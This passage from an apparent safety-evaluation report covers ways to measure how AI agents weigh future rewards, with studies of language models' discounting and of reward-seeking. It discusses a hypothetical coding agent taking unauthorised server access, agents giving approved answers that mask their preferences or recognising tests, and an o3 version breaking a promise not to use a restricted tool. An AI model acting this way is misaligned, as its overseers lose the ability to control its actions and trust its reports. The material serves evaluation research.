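A test that could support a claim about W needs four parts:

1. Find indifference points at widely spaced delays, up to the longest delay at which a harmful plan could still benefit the system.
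2. Repeat the same choices with both dates moved into the future, then ask again when the sooner date arrives.
3. Offer the system a commitment device at a price.
4. Repeat all of this at different ages, in different contexts and after each stage of training.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies the first half of step 2 to language models, checking whether they take a smaller reward when it is immediate but prefer a larger, later one when both are far away. Asking again when the date arrives is just as important, because some time-consistent agents also change their answer when both dates move. The last three columns show the pattern each discount function would produce (own reasoning).

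| Discount function | Reward needed as the delay grows | Both dates moved later | Asked again when the sooner date arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma = 0 | no amount is enough | indifferent | takes the immediate reward |
| Exponential | grows by the same factor each step | same choice | same choice |
| Hyperbolic | grows by smaller and smaller factors | may switch to the larger reward | may switch back |
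| Quasi-hyperbolic | jumps once, then grows by a constant factor | may switch to the larger reward | may switch back |
| Rolling window | stays at 1, then no amount is enough | may switch to the smaller reward | may switch back |
| Fixed deadline | stays at 1, then no amount is enough | may switch to the smaller reward | keeps that choice |
| Power discounting | grows by smaller and smaller factors | may switch to the larger reward | keeps that choice |

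Hyperbolic and power discounters look alike until the date of the reward arrives. Given a choice between 1 unit and 2 units one step later, a power discounter with weights 1/t² takes the smaller reward if it is immediate but plans to wait if it is 10 steps away, as the hyperbolic agent in the first section does. When the date arrives, however, the power discounter keeps to its plan, unlike the hyperbolic agent (own calculation).

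An agent with gamma = 0 can also look hyperbolic. It is indifferent between two future rewards, so it might pick the larger one out of habit, then switch to the smaller one when it becomes immediate. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, the evaluator can offer an immediate reward of 0.005 for switching to the smaller future reward. The agent with gamma = 0 accepts, but the hyperbolic agent with k = 9 refuses because, at a distance of 10 steps, it values the larger reward 0.009 more than the smaller one (own calculation).

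An agent that accepts a commitment offer, giving up reward to bind its later self, probably expects that self to have different preferences. A refusal is only weak evidence that the agent's preferences are consistent, because a naive agent, which doesn't foresee that its preferences will change, also refuses.

AI systems are easier than people to test repeatedly. An evaluator can save the system at a given age and put each question to a separate copy, so that no copy sees earlier answers and tries to match them. The evaluator should save the system at ages across the whole planned deployment, because a power discounter that looks short-sighted at step 10 may not be short-sighted at step 1,000.

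### How the stakes limit what a test can detect

Krueger and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own last move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that weighs later rewards directly cooperates only if its weight on the next step is above 1/2. If the evaluator already knows that the agent discounts exponentially, passing the test by defecting is strong evidence of short-sightedness, because gamma is then at most 0.5 and W at most 1, well below the 6 at which the coding agent takes the server access.

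Without that knowledge, a pass puts no limit on W. The agent from earlier with β = 0.01 and δ = 0.999 gives the next step a weight of only about 0.01, so it defects every time and passes easily. But its W is 9.99, which is still enough for it to take the server access.

An offer that costs c now and returns R after n steps can reveal a weight w(n) only if that weight is above c/R. A one-step offer would catch this agent only if it returned more than 100 times its cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cost must then be below 0.01, so ordinary randomness in the agent's choices could hide the result. If δ might be 0.9999, even an agent that passed at that level could have a W of 100 (own calculations).

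It is better to measure W directly. The evaluator offers a harmless improvement that adds 1 unit of reward at each later step, or some convenient fraction of a unit, and finds how much the agent would give up for it now. Dividing the sacrifice by the gain per step gives the total weight over the promised period (own calculations):

| How long the gain lasts | Exponential, gamma = 0.1 | Hyperbolic, k = 9 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.01, δ = 0.999 |
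|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 steps | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.11 | 0.81 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.11 | 1.07 | 9.99 |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent looks the most short-sighted of the three in a one-step test and the most patient once the gain lasts 100 steps. It refuses the server access in any test where the benefit lasts fewer than 918 steps, so a twenty-step evaluation would not reveal that it accepts access when the benefit lasts longer (own calculation). The test also works only if the agent believes that the gain will last as long as the evaluator promises.

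Each offer should expire if the agent doesn't take it. Otherwise a naive version of this agent would keep postponing, and the evaluator would record a refusal at every step even though the agent would rather act now than never.

If a system turns down 300 offers in a row, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (own calculation). A deployed agent may get far more than 300 opportunities.

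### What researchers have measured in language models

Most studies ask language models about money. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that OpenAI's GPT models had yearly discount rates of about 1.7 to 1.9 when prompted in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 1.9 to 2.2 in languages that mark it strongly. A dollar a year away was therefore worth 34 to 37 cents in the first group and 31 to 34 cents in the second (own conversion). This small difference came from the language of the prompt. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

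*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports the result most directly relevant to hyperbolic discounting. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then compared how well exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted these estimates. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve fitted it poorly. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, tended to go with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential one.

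This is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers don't follow a single discount factor. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that depends on the value of k as well as the hyperbolic shape. With k = 9 per month, a hyperbola gives a reward in 60 months a weight of only 0.002 (own calculation).

The study also couldn't show whether models reverse their preferences when both dates move, because one option was always immediate. It compared only two curves, and a quasi-hyperbolic one might also have fit better than the exponential. The researchers excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models that had one. The delayed offers were at most 30 times the immediate sum, so a model with β = 0.03 and δ = 0.999 per month would have refused them all, despite a W of about 30 (own calculation).

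A later study shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The models seemed three to eight times more patient than people, the opposite of the finding in *LLM economicus?* The researchers then tested two small Qwen3 models by varying the later sum in each question until the model switched its choice, up to 20 times the immediate sum. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is this report's conversion, which assumes that k is a daily rate.

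| Measurement | k | Value today of $1 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.0025 | $0.52 |
| Search for the switching point, median | 0.018 | $0.13 |
| Search for the switching point, mean | 0.076 | $0.03 |
| Same search with written reasoning, median | 0.037 | $0.07 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $0.17 |

The same model is more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient in the search. Even the search results omit its most impatient answers, because k can't be calculated for a question with no switching point. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it switched on only 10 of the 27 questions. On one of the other 17, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. A hyperbolic discounter would need a k above 2.7 to make that choice, which is over 1,000 times the questionnaire estimate (own calculation).

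Reasoning had a different effect on the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, which switched on 8 questions without written reasoning and 12 with it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that turning reasoning on or off changed how Qwen3-8B traded money against delay. Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models in the study showed no such pattern. A developer therefore can't rely on a measurement made in one reasoning mode if the model is deployed in another.

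Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, often with a stated deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, because it usually picked whichever option came first. When they swapped the order of the options, it chose the same sum in only 0% to 6% of these cases. With no deadline, it chose the same sum 92% of the time, so testing only prompts without a deadline would have missed the problem.

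The most capable models did much better. Several, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose the sum that could arrive by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. This result makes it more worthwhile to measure their discounting, but it doesn't show how they discount, because an agent that understands a deadline perfectly can have any discount function.

These studies give good evidence that language models' answers often fail to fit an exponential. They don't yet establish a stable k for any model, let alone a limit on W. If a safety case used one of these estimates, the number would mostly reflect how the questionnaire was designed.

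### Whether answers predict actions

A language model may answer a question about money by reproducing how people answer it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between smaller and smaller sums in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, and switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. When asked why, it referred to how humans value rewards and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its answer, but this one shows that the model had learned about research on discounting, so it could have produced a human-looking curve without having any time preference.

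The problem is worse for the agents that safety cases describe. Answering a question is an action with its own immediate reward. An agent with gamma = 0 cares only about immediate approval, so it gives patient answers if people approve of them. A far-sighted agent that wants to stay in service may give short-sighted answers if those are what people approve of (own reasoning). The agent's choices are informative only if it expects to receive the rewards they describe.

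Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences carry over to less restricted questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they valued most, by the researchers' earlier estimates, more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many options, but a safety case must also account for the rest of the answers. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its accuracy on held-out two-option questions rose from 73% to 91%, but the share of its open-ended answers that matched its top-ranked option fell from 37% to 30%. Training can apparently change a model's answers to two-option questions without making its open-ended answers follow them more closely. Neither experiment tested what models do when they act over many steps.

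A model's reasoning can contradict its answer. In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote that it preferred $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In another, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 today when the delayed payment changed by a dollar, but its final answer switched from "now" to "later".

Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle the matter, because a reviewer who can detect a preference there hasn't necessarily found the part that controls the model's choices. The same researchers could read a short-term or long-term preference from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 99% accuracy at the best layer. By adding a fixed pattern to that activity, they could also make long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. But the pattern worked best four to seven layers before the layer where the preference was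 easiest to read.

For the coding agent, the best evidence would come from its own work. Evaluators could let it spend part of a step on a harmless tool that improves later patches by a known amount, then vary how much of the step the tool takes and how long it lasts. This measures the weight the agent gives to later steps in the setting the safety case covers, although an agent that recognises the test could still behave differently.

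### What choices cannot reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Even perfect data about the agent's behaviour can leave its time preferences undetermined. An agent's refusal of the server access is equally consistent with gamma = 0 and with gamma = 0.99 combined with a belief that access would add less than 0.003 to each later patch (own calculation). The evaluator has to know how the agent values the outcomes before inferring anything about its time preferences from this choice.

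*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the discount function and wants to recover the rewards. The paper first defines what it means to act on a non-exponential discount function, because the agent's preferences may change over time. Besides naive and sophisticated agents, it defines *resolute* ones, which stick to the preferences they had at the start.

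In one example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits one step later. If a reward n steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + n), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one never buys it. An evaluator who knows the rewards needs only a single run to tell the three types apart. One who doesn't know them might conclude that the sophisticated agent dislikes gyms.

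Skalse and Abate then prove that behaviour under one discount function generally can't determine what the agent would do under another, even with unlimited data. The result covers nearly all environments that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps, provided that the two functions give the next step different weights. A small example shows why (own example). An agent gives the next step a weight of 0.1 and chooses between two options:

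- The right-hand option gives 0.5 now.
- The left-hand option either gives 2 at the next step or gives 0.2 now, depending on what the agent values.

The agent values the left-hand option at 0.2 in both cases, so it behaves the same way and the observer can't tell which case is true. If the agent gave the next step a weight of 0.9, it would value the left-hand option at 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and its choices would differ.

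For a safety case, this means that watching a short-sighted system gives little indication of what it would do with a longer horizon. If retraining or selection accidentally lengthened the horizon, evaluators couldn't predict the consequences from the system's earlier good behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, adds that for a wide class of behavioural models, even an arbitrarily small error in gamma can prevent reliable inference about rewards.

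An evaluator might hope to avoid these difficulties by replacing a hyperbolic agent with a similar exponential one. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, found that this can work well for a different purpose. They simulated a health app that nudges people towards a distant goal and away from a nearer distraction. If a person discounts hyperbolically, the app can treat them as exponential with

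γ = 1/(1 + k)

Under simplifying assumptions, Moore and colleagues prove that the app then always nudges the person when they need it. When the app also had to learn how its environment worked, this stand-in led to better decisions than a hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately but led the app to miss more of the nudges they needed.

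The stand-in matches the hyperbola at a delay of one step and falls below it at every longer delay, so it understates how strongly a distant goal attracts the person or a distant gain attracts the agent. This error is cautious for the app but dangerous in a safety case, where it also puts a limit on W that the real agent doesn't have.

An exponential used as a cautious substitute for a hyperbolic discount curve in a safety case must not fall below that curve. Over N later steps, the smallest gamma that meets this condition is (1 + kN)^(−1/N). A twenty-step episode has 19 later steps, so k = 9 gives a gamma of about 0.763 and a total weight of 3.2. This overestimates the true total of 0.38 but is still below the 6 needed for server access. For longer periods the required gamma approaches 1, and no exponential with gamma below 1 stays above a hyperbola forever (own derivation). Adding up the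 hyperbolic weights directly is simpler.

Moore and colleagues also leave out preference reversals and assume that k is known. They suggest estimating it in practice with the same kind of questionnaire that gave such unstable results for Qwen3-4B.

### Testing which incentives a model responds to

Asking a model about rewards doesn't work if it suspects a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, have tried changing what a model believes and watching whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

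The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks. The *grader gap* is the percentage of outputs in a given style when the grader prefers it, minus the percentage when the grader prefers the opposite.

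The grader and the user must want different things, because when the researchers gave models a belief about only one party in early experiments, the models tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that switched style might then have been trying to please its users. The researchers train the belief into the model because it may doubt a claim in its prompt or treat it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised a contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

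The main results come from intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during capabilities training that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
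|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's style also rose during training, though not equally in all of them, while results for conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the late version's behavior depended much more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. The change is also a reason to repeat any measurement at several stages of training, because tests of the early version would have missed most of the effect.

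The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they had partly chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. Another version, which had learned to cheat on tests for reward, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a similar version of the model Kimi K2.5. That version's developers at Redwood Research also thought it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

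A large grader gap doesn't show that a model cares about the future. An agent with gamma = 0 that wants only the present score would have one too, and an approval-directed agent is supposed to follow its overseer's ratings. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to later influence, and a short-horizon safety case needs that distinction.

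Evaluators could adapt the method to test whether the coding agent cares only about the present reward (own proposal). One copy of the agent would learn from documents saying that server access lasts for years, and the other from documents saying that it expires at the end of the step. The reviewers' scoring rules for access requests would be the same in both sets. If the agent cares only about the present reward, the two copies should ask for access equally often. If the first copy asks more often, later outcomes are probably influencing it. By varying the stated duration of access, evaluators could estimate the total weight the agent gives to outcomes over each period, as in the earlier table.

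The limits on stakes also apply here, since an agent with a small W would still refuse if the request required it to give up too much. Superrational reasoning could also produce a gap. If access lasts, an agent that expects its earlier selves to choose as it does has a reason to ask even with gamma = 0.

The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the belief it had learned. Højmark and colleagues found that this was common in some environments. Before treating an agent's indifference to later rewards as evidence of a short horizon, evaluators would need to show that it acts on such beliefs when they affect its immediate reward. The measurements also come from altered copies, and training on millions of words of invented documents might change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues matched the length, variety and tone of the two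 sets of documents to reduce this risk, but they say they can't rule out other differences that favour one party. Their conclusions cover only the kinds of task they tested, so evaluators would have to repeat the test on the work the system will do.
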